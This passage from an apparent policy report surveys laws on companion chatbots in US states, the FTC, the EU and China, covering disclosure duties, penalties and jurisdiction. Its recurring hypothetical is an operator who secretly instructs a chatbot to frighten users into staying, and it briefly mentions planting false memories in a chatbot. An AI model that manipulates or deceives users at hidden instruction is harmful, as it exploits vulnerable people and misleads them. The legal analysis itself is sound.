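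Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games. This history comes from JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature. It counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. (Elsewhere it gives 16 as the number of states rather than bills.)

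Several of the proposals were modelled on SB 243, and most have the same main provisions: regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, a crisis protocol, safety reports, and a ban on posing as a licensed health professional. Limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards appear mainly among the protections for minors. In some states, an operator could therefore break the law by frightening a minor into staying, but not by doing the same to an adult. One reason for the focus on minors is a White House executive order that discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but makes an exception for child safety.

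A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have gone further by requiring operators to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. The penalty would have been up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The bill would have applied only to operators with at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide, so it would not have covered a small hostile app. Legislators sent it for study instead of passing it.

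Any American ban on manipulative chatbots may also face a constitutional challenge. JCOTS reports debate over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, and whether users have a right to receive it. Its report recommends regulating design features instead of content, which might reduce this problem. For example, a rule against obstructing users who want to leave would not restrict what a chatbot can discuss.

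### The Federal Trade Commission

Congress had not passed a chatbot law when JCOTS published its report in August 2026. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors break reminders and crisis resources. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, regardless of the technology or the customer's age.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they evaluated the safety of their companion chatbots, limited harm to children and teenagers, and informed users and parents of the risks. The FTC opened the inquiry to gather information, without accusing the companies of breaking the law.

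If the FTC took up the example, deception would probably be easier to prove than unfairness. An operator who advertises a caring friend and secretly instructs it to frighten people has misled customers about something that matters to them. To prove unfairness, the FTC would need to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Under its long-standing policy, emotional distress alone does not usually make a practice unfair, so ordinary anxiety might not be enough.

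State attorneys general can bring similar cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026, alleging that it used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it promoted ChatGPT in a way that suggested clinical expertise. Both suits concern alleged commercial conduct, not an operator trying to hurt people.

### What disclosure can do

The most common duty in these laws is to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, which is probably the least useful duty against the operator in the example. As Michal Luria pointed out about manipulative goodbyes, nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine. Telling them again does not reveal that the operator instructed the chatbot to frighten them.

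Krook compares the effect to a magic show, where the audience knows the magician is deceiving them and falls for the trick anyway. He also cites a study funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when it was labeled as using AI. A required label could therefore make a hostile companion seem more honest. But Krook warns that studies of trust in AI advice have had mixed results.

Reminders could still help the minority of users who lose sight of what they are talking to. Liu Xiaochun, an expert quoted by Xinhua, wants chatbots to remind users when they begin to confuse virtual relationships with real ones. Such reminders might have helped the people in the study of delusional chat logs.

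A more useful disclosure would tell users what the operator wants from them, as the DISARM warnings did. But none of the disclosure duties described here requires operators to show users the system prompt.

### Proving a case and finding the operator

| | EU, Article 5 | China, Interim Measures | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the case would need | Changed behaviour and likely significant harm, plus manipulation or an exploited vulnerability | A companion that kept talking after a request to leave | No ban on the conduct if the user is an adult |
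| Who can act | Public authorities, though anyone can complain to them | Government agencies | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Main penalty | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Suspension, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
| Operators based abroad | Covered if they offer the system in the EU | Disputed | Covered if they serve users in California |

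Under California's statute, a person can claim $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal costs, although SiliconANGLE (2025) describes $1,000 as the maximum. The Chinese fines would have little effect on a large company, for which a suspension would be a more serious penalty.

In most cases, the best evidence would be the system prompt, which the operator controls. Chinese providers have to keep logs, and they must submit a safety assessment before they launch a companion service and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. But a dishonest operator could leave a secret instruction to manipulate users out of its assessment. In the United States, a court can order a company to hand over its system prompt once someone has sued, but a user who blames their anxiety on their own loneliness would have no reason to sue.

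Lawyers disagree about whether the Chinese rules apply to companies abroad. Latham & Watkins think it unlikely, because the Measures do not mention foreign providers, while an earlier Chinese regulation on generative AI expressly covers them. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, thought that the draft's wording could include services offered from abroad to people in China.

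European and Californian law can cover a foreign operator, but collecting a fine or damages is difficult if the operator has no money or staff in Europe or California, and close to impossible if nobody knows who it is. China's rules partly solve this by requiring app stores to check a companion app's safety assessment and remove apps that break the rules, so the authorities can block an app without finding its owner. Neither Article 5 nor SB 243 gives app stores a similar duty, and a companion that runs on a website would avoid the stores anyway.

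These laws mainly regulate the companies that provide chatbots. The AI Act's duties for users of AI systems don't apply to individuals acting for purely personal reasons. If an abusive ex-partner unlocked someone's phone and planted false memories in their companion chatbot, the victim would have to rely mostly on ordinary laws against harassment and computer misuse.
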